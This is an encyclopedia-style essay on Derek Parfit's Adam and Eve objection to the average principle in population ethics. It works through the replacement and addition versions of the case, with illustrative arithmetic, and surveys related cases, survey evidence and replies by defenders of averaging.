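# Parfit's Adam and Eve objection to the average principle in population ethics

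## The average principle and Parfit's two versions of the case

The Adam and Eve objection is an argument in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. It challenges the average principle, also called averagism, which is the view that, other things equal, the better outcome is the one with the higher average lifetime well-being among everyone who ever lives. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a history in which only Eve and Adam ever live, both wonderfully well, and compared it with a history containing a billion billion other people whose lives are almost as good. The average is higher when there are only two people. How much this counts against the average principle depends on whether the billion billion people live instead of Eve and Adam or in addition to them, a detail that many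 summaries omit.

### Comparing outcomes with different numbers of people

Moral arguments often take the population as given, but some choices also determine who will exist. Parfit describes a couple who cannot decide whether to have another child. The child's life would be well worth living, and its existence would not, on balance, be worse for anyone else. Some people think it would be better if this extra life were lived. Others see no moral reason to have the child, and Parfit observes that they often appeal to the average principle.

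"Better" here applies to outcomes, not to acts or persons. In this sense, it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had never happened. Someone can therefore think that an extra happy life makes the world better and still deny that anyone has a duty to produce it.

Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that the outcomes are whole histories, which run from the remote past to the remote future and include everyone who is ever born. Each person in a history has a level of lifetime well-being, a number for how good that entire life is for the person who lives it. A life worth living is one with a positive level. Parfit insisted on whole lives because, if the average covered only the people alive after we act, we could raise it by killing everyone except the most ecstatic, an implication he calls absurd. An average over lifetimes avoids this implication because the victims still count,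 and their early deaths lower the average if their remaining years would have been good.

Take a history with n people at levels w₁, w₂, and so on up to wₙ. Then:

- Total well-being = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
- Average well-being = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

According to the total principle, the better outcome, other things equal, is the one with the greater sum of well-being. According to the average principle, it is the one with the greater sum per person. The two principles always agree when both outcomes contain the same number of people, because dividing both sums by the same number does not change their order. They can disagree when the number of people differs. The introductory survey *Population Ethics* compares 100 people at level 10 with 200 people at level 5. Both groups have a total of 1,000, so the total principle ranks them equally, while the average principle ranks the smaller group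 higher because its average is twice as high.

The total principle also differs from the average principle in needing a zero point, since an extra life adds to the sum only if its level is positive. Under the average principle, adding 50 to everyone's level, or subtracting 500, changes every average by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Whether a life is worth living therefore doesn't, in itself, affect what the average principle implies about adding it.

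Measuring the quality of lives with precise numbers is a simplification. Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit's Puzzle*, lists the assumptions behind it, including that one number can sum up a life and that the lives of different people fit on one scale. Parfit believed only in "rough or partial comparability". The Adam and Eve case still works fairly well without precise numbers, because if nobody's life is better than Eve's and Adam's, and some lives are worse, the average falls below theirs whatever numbers we choose.

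### The Repugnant Conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who complained that political economists of Malthus's school seemed to assume that population should grow only to the point of greatest average happiness. Sidgwick thought that utilitarians should aim at the greatest total happiness. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, notes that many economists appealed to the average principle and that some made it true by definition.

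The total principle implies that, for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and it gave philosophers a new reason to consider the average principle. To use Kitcher's figures, suppose that ten billion people live at level 100, for a total of 10¹², while in a second population 10²⁰ people live at level 0.00001. Hardly anything good happens in any of these second lives (Parfit later imagined people with nothing but "muzak and potatoes"), but their total is 10¹⁵, a thousand times greater, so the second population is better on the total principle. Parfit compared it to a vast heap of milk bottles that each hold a single drop but together contain more milk than a small number of full bottles.

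Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to give up the total principle, and the average principle is the obvious alternative. The averages in the example are 100 and 0.00001, and no increase in population size can make up the difference. The average principle also handles a problem that Parfit had discussed for several chapters. Our choices often change which people will exist, so a policy can leave future people badly off without making any of them worse off than they would have been otherwise. The average principle compares quality of life regardless of who exists, so it still implies that the outcome with the lower quality of life is worse.

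Parfit thought the average principle went too far. It gives value only to quality, whereas the total principle gives value only to quantity, and he held that the best theory would give value to both. But populations of ten billion are a poor test of this. Many people believe that extra good lives matter less and less as numbers grow, and that in a world as full as ours their value has more or less run out. In large populations, this moderate belief and the average principle give much the same answers. They disagree when very few people exist, which is presumably why the test case has only two people.

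### The case in section 143

Adam and Eve first appear about twenty pages before the section that made them well known. In the earlier passage, Parfit compares a history containing only them with one in which "millions of people" have lives that are very good but not quite as good. The first history is better on the average principle, and Parfit remarks that some people accept this.

Section 143, "Why We Ought to Reject the Average Principle", raises the number to a billion billion and then separates two comparisons.

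In the replacement version, the billion billion people live instead of Eve and Adam. The average principle implies that this would be worse. Parfit finds this hard to believe but "not absurd", because he thinks it is bad that no one's life is quite as good as Eve's and Adam's would have been. The history with the billion billion people is worse in this one way, even if most of us would think it better on the whole.

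In the addition version, Eve and Adam live their wonderful lives and the billion billion people live "not instead but in addition". The average principle again implies that the larger history is worse. This is the implication that Parfit calls absurd, and the objection depends on it.

Part of the reason the two verdicts differ so much in plausibility is a weaker claim that Parfit had already endorsed, the Two-Level Quality View. According to this view, it is a bad feature of an outcome, though not necessarily a decisive one, if everyone in it is worse off than everyone who would otherwise have lived. This is true of the replacement version but not of the addition version, where the two best lives occur in both histories. Parfit suspected that believers in the average had accepted the weaker view and then "rashly" changed "all" to "on average". If he was right, the average principle can draw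 support in the replacement version from a claim most people accept, but it has no such support in the addition version.

Parfit calls what happens in the addition version "mere addition", which occurs when one of two outcomes contains extra people whose lives are worth living, who affect no one else, and whose existence involves no social injustice. In the original illustration, before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, the Americas might have been empty or might have held people somewhat worse off than those in the Old World, with neither group aware of the other. The billion billion people must be similarly separate from Eve and Adam. This is harder to imagine if they are descendants, because children usually affect their parents a great deal, so it is easier to picture them on another continent or in a later age. Parfit claims that lowering the average in this way cannot plausibly be called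 bad, a point an endnote credits to the philosopher Jeff McMahan.

### The arithmetic

Put Eve and Adam at level 100 and the billion billion others (10¹⁸ people) at level 99.

| History | People | Total well-being | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve and Adam alone | 2 | 200 | 100 |
| Replacement version | 10¹⁸ | 99 × 10¹⁸ | 99 |
| Addition version | 10¹⁸ + 2 | 99 × 10¹⁸ + 200 | 99.000000000000000002 (approximately) |

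Total well-being is highest in the addition version, slightly lower in the replacement version, and far lower when only Eve and Adam exist. Average well-being is highest when only Eve and Adam exist, and almost exactly one point lower in the other two cases.

As the last column shows, the addition version is very slightly better than the replacement version on the average principle, because Eve and Adam raise the average by about two parts in a billion billion. Parfit therefore finds the principle's verdict absurd for the better of the two large histories and almost tolerable for the worse one. A bigger fall in the average cannot explain why the addition verdict is so much harder to accept. A defender of the unmodified principle also cannot keep one verdict and drop the other, since both follow from the same way of calculating the average.

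Summaries often merge the two versions or give only the replacement version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that, on the average principle, a single person at a slightly higher level would be better than any population with very good lives. *Population Ethics* gives a case in which the principle ranks one person above ten billion extremely happy people because that person is happier still. Both are replacement cases, so both rest on the comparison that Parfit said was not absurd. Kitcher also opens with the replacement version, but later works through both comparisons, with one person at 100 and ten billion at 99.99999. Kitcher rejects averaging because of the addition case, then finds the replacement ranking counterintuitive as well. Kitcher's formal condition on any acceptable theory takes the replacement form, requiring that, for some numbers and levels, a population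 at a slightly lower level count as better than another at a higher one. Parfit's argument does not need a condition this strong, because someone could think quality so important that Adam and Eve should not be replaced by any number of slightly less fortunate people, and still find it incredible that adding those people would make the world worse.

### When an extra life lowers the average

The addition version is one instance of a general rule. Suppose that n people have average well-being m, so that their total is nm. One more person now lives at level w and affects nobody. The new average is (nm + w)/(n + 1), and the change is:

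(nm + w)/(n + 1) − m = (w − m)/(n + 1)

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the change depends only on whether w is above or below m. If Eve and Adam are both at 100, adding a third person at 99 lowers the average by 1/3, but if they are both at 98, adding the same person with the same life raises it by 1/3. On the total principle, the newcomer adds 99 in both cases.

Each newcomer lowers the average by less than the one before. After k newcomers at level 99, the average is 99 + 2/(k + 2), so the first 98 lower it from 100 to 99.02, and the rest of the billion billion lower it by less than another fiftieth of a point. The case uses such a large number to make the quantity of good life at stake enormous while the loss in the average stays below one point.

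The average principle also fits poorly with the views of some people drawn to it. Those who see no moral reason to have the happy child tend to regard the extra life as neutral, but under the formula it is neutral only when w equals m exactly. Otherwise the child makes the world better or worse, depending on how well off everyone else has been or will be, including, as Parfit points out, the ancient Egyptians.

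The average principle gives no weight to population size in itself. Greaves states the principle with a second clause, that outcomes with equal averages are equally good, so two people at level 100 and a billion people at level 100 are tied. A billion people at 101 would be better than either. Small populations rank higher in the examples only because their members are better off. Grill (2023), who defends a revised form of averaging, uses the label "Minimalism" in *The Sum of Averages* for the objection that averaging ranks a tiny population above a huge one even where people live well. Taken alone, that description suggests that the tiny population ranks higher because it is small, and it leaves open whether the large population replaces the small one or includes it.

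In section 143 Parfit claims only that a history with nobody but Eve and Adam "might be" the best, and he writes earlier that such a principle "could imply" this. Two people would make the best history only if no other possible history had an average as high as theirs. That may well be false, because perhaps nobody could live as well in a world of two as in a world with friends, medicine and music. The average principle would then favour the larger world. The encyclopedia's claim about a single slightly happier person also needs qualifying. It holds wherever a slightly higher level is possible, but a trillion people at that higher level would be better than the original population by just as much.

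## The argument that adding good lives cannot make the world worse

Step by step, the objection from the addition version runs as follows:

1. On the average principle, if one of two histories has a lower average lifetime well-being and other things are equal, that history is worse.
2. Adding the billion billion people to Eve and Adam lowers the average, and other things are equal.
3. So the average principle implies that the larger history is worse.
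4. The larger history differs from the smaller one only by mere addition.
5. Mere addition cannot make a history worse.
6. So the larger history is not worse, and the average principle is false.

The argument is valid, and its only premise open to dispute is that mere addition cannot make a history worse. The other premises are a definition, some arithmetic and stipulations about the case. Greaves finds it puzzling how a change could make a history worse if it only adds people who are, if anything, glad to be alive and are not hurting anyone.

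The claim does not imply that extra good lives make the world better, so people who think such lives are neutral can accept it. But it also covers lives that are barely worth living, and Greaves notes that many people are willing, on reflection, to reject it. Parfit's case requires a narrower claim. The extra people in it live almost as well as anyone ever does, so he needs only the claim that adding lives this good does not make things worse. Suppose someone thinks that adding a person makes an outcome better if that person's well-being is above a critical level and worse if it is below. If the critical level is 10, adding people at level 5 is bad, but adding people at level 99 is very good. Someone with this view rejects the general claim but still agrees with Parfit about Eve and Adam.

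### Why "worse for no one" is not enough

Parfit asserts the claim in section 143 and does little to defend it. The natural defence is that the larger history is worse for no one, but Parfit cannot rely on this because of his non-identity argument earlier in the book. If a 14-year-old girl has a child now and gives it a bad start in life, this is not worse for that child, because if she had waited she would have had a different child. Parfit still believes it would have been better if she had waited, so an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

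Parfit can point out that when the girl does not wait, a worse life replaces a better one, whereas Eve and Adam's lives are unchanged by the extra people. He draws a similar distinction about suffering. Extra people whose lives are worth living will still suffer at times, which increases the amount of suffering in the world. It would be better if they suffered less, but not if they had never existed. Similarly, it would be better if the billion billion people lived as well as Eve and Adam, but it does not follow that the world would be better without them. Someone can therefore care about the quality of life without objecting to every fall in the average. This is not a proof, because a convinced averagist will say that it would be better either if the extra people had better lives or if they had never existed.

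*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) argues from a more basic premise, which Huemer calls the Modal Pareto Principle. It holds that if everyone who would exist in either of two outcomes would rationally prefer the first out of self-interest, the first is better. In Parfit's case, suppose that Eve and Adam rise from level 100 to level 101 when the others are added. Eve and Adam have reason to prefer the larger history because they gain a point, and the others do because they get a good life instead of none. But the average falls to about 99, so the average principle ranks the larger history as worse.

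This argument is compatible with Parfit's view about the girl. Her two possible children would have opposite preferences, so the Modal Pareto Principle does not apply to her choice. But the argument assumes that a person can rationally prefer a good life to never existing, and Parfit thought it defensible either to claim or to deny that causing someone to exist can benefit them. Huemer replies that this dispute makes no difference in cases like this, because if we ignore the interests of the added people, only Eve and Adam are left to consider, and they are better off.

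### Egyptology and Hell Three

Parfit supports the objection with further cases, including one in which the value of a child's birth depends, on the average principle, partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were two billion ancient Egyptians, the other eight billion people in history average 55, and a couple could have a child who would live at level 60. If the Egyptians lived at level 40, the overall average is 52 and the child would raise it, but if they lived at level 90, the average is 62 and the child would lower it. An archaeological discovery could thus change whether the principle implies that the child's birth makes things better or worse. Parfit replies that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

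McMahan raised a forerunner of this objection in a review essay in the journal *Ethics* in October 1981, which Parfit credits in endnotes 41 and 42 of *Reasons and Persons*. McMahan accepts Parfit's reply to the charge that the average principle favours killing, which is to average over everyone who ever lives. But McMahan objects that whether someone should have a child now would then depend partly on how well off, and how numerous, people were in the Stone Age. McMahan thinks these facts would be irrelevant even if we knew them, and allows that our not knowing them may be a problem for every theory that judges acts by their consequences. McMahan grants that a child's position relative to its contemporaries might matter for the sake of equality, but sees no reason to care about inequality between the living and people in the remote past.

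McMahan also makes the point about mere addition in the essay, and he credits Parfit for it. He quotes an unpublished 1973 draft in which Parfit objects to condemning a lower average that involves "no loss of any kind, but mere addition". McMahan remarks that the average principle's verdict here could be taken as a reductio of the principle. The central idea was therefore Parfit's own, more than ten years before the book. McMahan's discussion of the principle does not include Eve and Adam, the contrast between "instead of" and "in addition to", or the case that Parfit calls Hell Three.

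In Hell Three, most people have lives much worse than nothing. Sadistic tyrants make them suffer and prevent them from killing themselves. The tyrants truthfully promise that, if the victims have children, the children will suffer slightly less. Suppose that 1,000 victims at level −100 have 1,000 children at level −90. Leaving the few tyrants aside, the average rises from −100 to −95, while total well-being falls from −100,000 to −190,000. Parfit concludes that, on the average principle, the victims ought to have these children.

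Hell Three reverses the addition version, in which good lives count against Eve and Adam's history because better ones exist. Here, terrible lives count in a history's favour because worse ones exist. Since the average principle has no zero point, adding people at level −90 to people at level −100 counts the same as adding people at level 20 to people at level 10. Hell Three is also harder to resist, because some people think a world can have too many good lives, but hardly anyone who considers the matter directly thinks that adding victims makes a world of torment better.

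### The Sadistic Conclusion and separability

The average principle also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius introduced in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). This is the claim that it can be better to add people with lives not worth living than to add people with lives worth living. The average principle implies this because a few miserable people can lower an average less than a great many happy ones. If 110 people are at level 100, adding one person at level −10 lowers the average to about 99.009, while adding Parfit's billion billion people at level 99 lowers it to almost exactly 99. On the average principle, adding the one miserable person is therefore better.

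Huemer argues that any theory that gives some weight to average well-being faces the same problem, even if it also gives weight to other values. In a version of his example, we start with 1,000 people at level 100. If we add one person at level −1, the total is 99,999 and the average is about 99.9. If we instead add a million people at level 0.000001, the total is 100,001 but the average is about 0.1. With larger populations and smaller amounts of well-being, the totals can be as close as we like while the averages stay far apart, so even a slight concern for the average favours adding the unhappy person. This fits Parfit's claim that the average principle is unacceptable even as one part of a theory with several principles. The example is less disturbing than Hell Three, though, because the million added people have lives that are barely worth living.

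Like averaging, theories with a positive critical level imply the Sadistic Conclusion. Greaves explains that they count adding enough lives just below that level as worse than adding a few lives below zero. But these theories avoid Hell Three, since they all imply that adding a life at level −90 makes the world worse, whoever else exists.

In both Egyptology and Hell Three, the average principle violates separability, the condition that the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on people who exist in both and are as well off in one as in the other. The Egyptians lived as they did whether or not the couple have a child, and the victims in Hell Three suffer just as much whether or not they have children, so separability requires us to disregard both groups. The total principle satisfies separability because a new person at level w always adds w to the total. So do theories with a fixed critical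 level, on which the new person adds w minus that level. Under the average principle, the same person changes the average by (w − m)/(n + 1), which depends on the number of other people, n, and their average level, m.

Separability lets us remove Eve and Adam from both histories in Parfit's case and ask whether a billion billion excellent lives are worse than no lives at all. Few people would say that they are. But separability doesn't settle the question by itself, since a theory with a critical level of 99.5 satisfies it and still counts each of those lives as a loss. Separability is also a demanding condition. Anyone who thinks that inequality between people is bad in itself has a reason to reject it, because the value of adding someone then depends on how well off others are. The objection to the average principle is therefore safer if it rests on the particular cases than on separability.

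### The Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit needed to rebut the average principle to make a larger argument, the Mere Addition Paradox, which compares three outcomes. In A, everyone has an excellent life. A+ contains the same people, as well off as in A, and a second group of the same size whose lives are worth living but less good. Neither group knows that the other exists. B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, at about four-fifths of the level in A. The table gives illustrative figures.

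| Outcome | People and levels | Average well-being | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | 1 million at 100, 1 million at 50 | 75 | 150 million |
| B | 2 million at 80 | 80 | 160 million |

Many people are inclined to believe three things about these outcomes. A+ is not worse than A, because the only difference is mere addition. B is better than A+, because the worse-off half gain 30 points each, the better-off half lose only 20, and everyone ends up equal. And B is worse than A, because the only difference is that B has more people, all of them worse off than the people in A. These beliefs cannot all be true, because if A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A must be better than A+, which contradicts the first belief.

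The average principle would remove the contradiction by ranking A+ below A. Parfit introduces A and A+ in section 142, then uses the Eve and Adam case in the next section to block this solution. The extra people in that case are so numerous and so well off that calling their existence bad seems incredible. Parfit adds that we cannot reject the belief about A+ merely because it conflicts with the other two, since we could say the same of each of them. To reject it, we would have to believe, considering only A and A+, that it was bad in itself that the extra people ever lived.

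Someone could agree that the average is irrelevant and still think A+ worse because it is unequal. Parfit rejects this too. One version of this view uses maximin, which ranks outcomes by how well off their worst-off members are. The worst-off people are at level 100 in A and level 50 in A+, so A is better by maximin. Parfit answers that the worst-off level is higher in A only because certain people with good lives do not exist there, which is not a good feature of A. Egalitarians who do not use maximin may still object to the inequality in A+. Parfit agrees that it is a bad feature, but denies that every way of avoiding it would be an improvement. It would be better if the extra people were as well off as the others, but not if they had never lived. The same answer applies to the one-point gap between Adam and Eve and everyone else.

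People who hold that mere addition makes the world better must conclude that B is better than A, and by repeating the argument they reach the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit avoids this by claiming only that A+ is not worse than A. Two outcomes may be only roughly comparable, like a novelist and a poet competing for the same prize, so "not worse than" need not mean "at least as good as". It then follows only that B is not worse than A. Even this weaker claim about mere addition is hard to fit into a complete theory. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* proves that, in a large class of principles that meet a fairly mild condition, none can both accept mere addition and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

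### Survey evidence

Parfit appeals to what people can plausibly believe, and experiments have tested what they do believe. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 American participants in total. Most participants cared about both average and total happiness. When two happy populations had the same average, they slightly preferred the larger one overall, although they preferred one billion people to ten billion. When the totals were equal, they clearly preferred 4,000 people at level 60 to 6,000 at level 40.

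Participants also thought that adding one extremely happy person made a world better and that adding one extremely unhappy person made it worse. This does not help to decide between the average and total principles, which give the same answer here because the original worlds were either empty or contained only people at level 0. The ratings were more extreme for an empty world than for one with ten billion people at level 0, which suggests that participants' judgments were not separable.

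The experiment closest to Parfit's case had 482 participants after exclusions. Some participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at level 100 with one of 2,000 people, half at level 100 and half at level 10, 50 or 90. The two halves lived too far apart to meet. Others saw the same populations with negative levels. Caviola and colleagues told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think hard. In the table, 1 is the strongest preference for the better average, 7 is the strongest preference for the better total, and 4 means the two civilisations are equally good.

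| Level of the extra 1,000 people | Happy, intuition | Happy, reflection | Unhappy, intuition | Unhappy, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or −10 | 2.71 | 3.39 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| 50 or −50 | 3.11 | 3.86 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| 90 or −90 | 4.17 | 4.48 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

These results give little support to the general claim that mere addition never makes things worse, since participants preferred the smaller population when the extra people were at level 10. They give more support to the narrower claim that adding people who live almost as well as the rest, as in Parfit's case, does not make things worse. With such additions, the preference for the smaller population disappeared, and participants who had thought hard leaned towards the larger one.

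More surprisingly, when the populations were unhappy, participants tended to prefer the one with an extra thousand people in misery, even at level −90, which is the verdict that Parfit calls absurd in Hell Three. Yet when Caviola and colleagues asked about additions in general terms, participants said it was bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if they were less unhappy than average, and good for new happy people to do so, even if they were less happy than average. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge each population as a whole when they see two side by side, and think about the added lives only when asked about them specifically.

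In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, a public evaluation commissioned by The Unjournal, Bruers (2025) praises the work but notes that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys. The wording matters here because the sample question describes two possible civilisations, only one of which could come into existence, without saying that the 1,000 best-off people in the larger one are the same people who make up the smaller one. A participant could therefore have read it as a choice between two entirely different groups, which is closer to Parfit's replacement version than to the addition version.

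## Replies that keep the average principle unchanged

Anyone who keeps the average principle unchanged has to accept that adding a billion billion good lives would make Eve and Adam's history worse. Defenders can try to make this verdict easier to believe or argue that it matters less than Parfit thought.

### What a tiny world lacks

Grill suggests accepting what he calls Minimalism and denying that it is implausible. His most extreme example is a history in which only one person is alive at any time, and each lives happily and clones herself on her deathbed. This history may seem far from ideal because a solitary life is not the best kind of life, in which case each person's well-being is lower than we supposed. Or it may seem so because a tiny population has almost no culture, diversity or complexity. Grill thinks these things may have value apart from anyone's well-being, and that we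 can easily confuse their value with the value of the extra people's well-being. To separate the two, he proposes imagining that we add exact copies of existing lives, which bring no new culture or variety. Someone who values these copies less than unique lives values something besides well-being.

An averagist can fairly reply to the replacement version that the world of a billion billion people is better overall because it has a culture, with orchestras and universities, that a world of two lacks, even though it is worse in terms of well-being. The average principle allows this reply because it applies only when other things are equal.

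The reply is much weaker against the addition version. Culture might explain why the larger history seems better than the smaller one, but Parfit claims only that it is not worse. Even if the extra people create no culture, we have no reason to think their existence bad.

Imagining copies doesn't supply a reason either. Exact copies of Eve and Adam would live at level 100, so adding a billion billion of them would not change the average. To match Parfit's case, we need near copies at level 99, such as people who live Eve's life with a few more headaches. Many of us might feel that these people would add nothing of value, but the average principle implies that they would make the world worse. Grill's own intuition is that an extra future life at an unexceptional positive level has no value, which is different from having negative value. When he ties Minimalism to Eve and Adam, he cites Parfit's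 earlier passage about them, not section 143.

### Neutrality about extra lives

Grill expects people who like averaging to be fairly neutral about adding people. In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) argues that economists share this intuition. When they estimate the benefits of saving a young person's life, they almost never include the well-being of the children and grandchildren who will exist as a result.

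Broome also reports an argument by the philosopher Jan Narveson that adding a good life does not in itself make a history better. Narveson argues that one history is better than another only if it is better for someone, and that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because a person who never exists has no level of well-being to compare.

Broome suspects that the intuition that extra lives are neutral explains much of averaging's popularity among economists, who want to make people better off and have no interest in having many people. But we can raise an average either by improving the lives of existing people or by adding people who are better off than they are. The average principle favours both, though only the first appeals to someone who is neutral about extra lives. Broome therefore calls it "a failed attempt to capture this intuition".

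If extra good lives are neutral, adding the billion billion people to Eve and Adam's history makes it neither better nor worse, so the average principle is wrong about the addition version. Narveson's argument does not help defend the principle, because the larger history isn't worse for anyone. Neutrality about adding people does not directly apply to the replacement version, where the two histories have nobody in common.

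An averagist might answer that neutrality cannot be exactly right, as an example from Broome shows. In it, a couple who both live at level 1 could have no child, a child at level 1 or a child at level 2. If adding a child is always neutral, having no child is exactly as good as having either child, so the two histories with a child are equally good. But the one with the happier child is clearly better. The average principle avoids this contradiction, because the averages are 1, 1 and 4/3. But so do the total principle and any other theory that gives each history a single number, so the example is no special reason to prefer averaging.

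Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, keeps averaging as a way to rank outcomes and seeks neutrality about creating people in an account of what we ought to do. He adds a principle, Independence of the Unaffected, under which we should consider only people whose well-being depends on our choice, including those who will exist only if we choose one way. Suppose someone can bring about the addition version. Eve and Adam live at level 100 either way, so the chooser can ignore them and compare a billion billion people at level 99 with nobody. An empty population has no average, because we cannot divide zero by zero. The two options are therefore incomparable, and the chooser has no reason either to create the extra people or to refrain.

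On this view, a couple can also ignore the ancient Egyptians when deciding whether to have children. But the ranking of the histories, which is what Parfit objected to, doesn't change. Nebel accepts that the average principle still makes the value of a child depend on the Egyptians, but he thinks our intuitions about such cases mainly concern what we should do. His principle doesn't avoid the objection in the replacement version, where everyone's existence depends on the choice, so the chooser ought to pick Eve and Adam.

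The permission to create the extra people can also disappear if Eve and Adam would gain from their existence. Suppose that Eve and Adam would each rise from 100 to 101 if the others existed. The choice would then affect Eve and Adam, so the chooser would have to count them and compare an average of 100 with an average of about 99. Creating the others would therefore be wrong. Nebel considers a smaller case of this kind, in which averaging implies that people should not have a child who would make them better off, and replies that we may pursue our own good within limits. That might excuse Eve and Adam if the decision were theirs, but it would not excuse anyone deciding on their behalf.

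### Choosing as if you might be anyone

The economist John Harsanyi offered a positive argument for averaging. To judge two histories impartially, imagine that you will live one of the lives in whichever history you choose, with an equal chance of living each. If there are n lives, your expected well-being is:

(1/n)w₁ + (1/n)w₂ + … + (1/n)wₙ

This is the average, so a self-interested chooser picks the history with the higher average. John Rawls made this kind of reasoning famous with the "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles for their society without knowing who they are. He thought they would prefer the average principle to the total principle, but argued that they would choose his own principles of justice over both.

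In the addition version, the smaller history guarantees you a life at level 100. The larger one gives you a life at level 99, except for a chance of about two in a billion billion that you are Eve or Adam. You would choose the smaller history both here and in the replacement version. If the argument works, it supports the verdict that Parfit calls absurd.

In section 133 of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit rejects the method because it assumes that we will certainly exist whatever we choose, although our choice affects how many people exist. He compares this to assuming that we are men when we choose a principle that would disadvantage women. Some writers respond by giving the choosers a chance of never existing. If there are N possible people and never existing counts as zero, each chooser's expected well-being is total well-being divided by N, which leads to the total principle. Parfit rejects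 this as well, because we can imagine a different history in which we never existed, but we cannot suppose that we never exist in the actual one. He concludes that the method does not apply to questions about how many people there should be.

Nebel finds the comparison with women unconvincing. A rule that harms women leaves actual women worse off, but when a population is smaller, nobody is disadvantaged by not existing, and there are no non-existent people for the choosers to treat unfairly. This seems right, but even if the choosers are not biased against anyone, their preference may not show which history is better.

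To see why, suppose you choose the smaller history and then learn who you would have been in the larger one. If you would have been Adam or Eve, the choice made no difference to you, because you live at level 100 in both. If you would have been one of the others, you gained nothing, because you do not exist in the smaller history. You preferred the smaller history only because you imagined exchanging a life at level 99 for one at level 100, which no one in the case can do. When the same people exist in both outcomes, a chooser's risk of a worse life corresponds to somebody's actual loss, but here no one loses anything if the larger history is chosen.

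Parfit has a second objection, which applies even if we may assume that we exist. In Hell One, the last generation consists of ten innocent people who suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, it is ten million innocent people who suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. If you were certain to be in one of them, you would choose Hell Two because you would suffer for one day less. But Hell Two contains almost a million times as much suffering, and Parfit thinks it is plainly worse. Nebel concedes that cases involving miserable lives are the most decisive objections to averaging. He also doubts that the veil of ignorance gives an argument for averaging that does not beg the question. He values the veil for showing that averaging can be impartial while being based only on what is good for people.

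### Comparing the costs

An averagist can admit that the verdict on Eve and Adam counts against the average principle and ask whether any other theory does better. In *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, Pressman (2015) observes that seemingly every theory of population ethics has unpalatable implications. He argues that we should endorse the average view, despite a near consensus that it is absurd.

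The average principle avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by ranking A+ below A, which is the main advantage to weigh against the cost. Many other theories that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion also have to reject Parfit's general claim about mere addition.

But a critical-level view can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without condemning lives as good as those in Parfit's case. With a critical level of c, the value of a history is:

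Value = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

If c is 10, Eve and Adam's history has a value of 180, and each extra person at level 99 adds 89. Lives at level 0.00001, like those in Kitcher's version of the Repugnant Conclusion, each subtract almost 10, so no number of them could be better than ten billion excellent lives. Like averaging, this view implies the Sadistic Conclusion, but it avoids Hell Three.

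The average principle still has one advantage for people who care most about quality. Under a critical-level principle with a critical level of 10, a little over 900 billion people at level 11 would be better than ten billion at level 100. Under the average principle, a larger number of worse lives never outranks a smaller number of better ones. That is a reason to tolerate its verdict in the replacement version, but not in the addition version, where Eve and Adam keep their lives.

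### The actual population

Another response is that the case is too unrealistic to matter. *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that Parfit's arguments rely on situations that cannot exist in an actual polity. Parfit distinguishes deeply impossible cases, which would require a major change in the laws of nature, from cases that are only technically impossible, for example because we lack the resources. He thinks that technical impossibility does not weaken a case as a test of a principle. Adam and Eve's case seems impossible only in this weaker sense, if at all. The first couple could have died childless, and we can imagine a universe with room for a billion billion people.

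Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a result that gives the appeal to reality more substance. Suppose that a background population of z people, with average well-being c, will exist and be equally well off whatever we do. We can add a group of k people whose total well-being is T. The overall average will then be:

(cz + T)/(z + k) = c + (T − ck)/(z + k)

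T − ck is the group's value on a critical-level view whose critical level is c, the background average. If z is much larger than any group we might add, z + k is nearly the same for every option, so the group with the greater critical-level value also gives the higher average. The average principle therefore agrees with this critical-level view when the background population is large enough.

For example, suppose that everyone in the background population is at level 10, and we can add either two people at level 100 or twenty people at level 20. With a critical level of 10, these additions have values of 180 and 200, so adding the twenty is better on the critical-level view. It is also better on the average principle, but only when the background population exceeds 160.

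| Background population | Average with two people at 100 | Average with twenty people at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 11.76 | 11.67 |
| 160 | 11.11 | 11.11 |
| 1,000 | 10.18 | 10.20 |

Parfit's addition version is even easier to overturn. If just one other person lives at level 10, the average for that person, Eve and Adam is 70, and every newcomer at level 99 raises it.

The actual background population is vast if animals count. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 100 billion mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that one in ten died each year. That gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ humans alive today. Most small animals live briefly and many die in infancy, so average welfare is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. On the average principle, adding almost any good human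 life is then an improvement.

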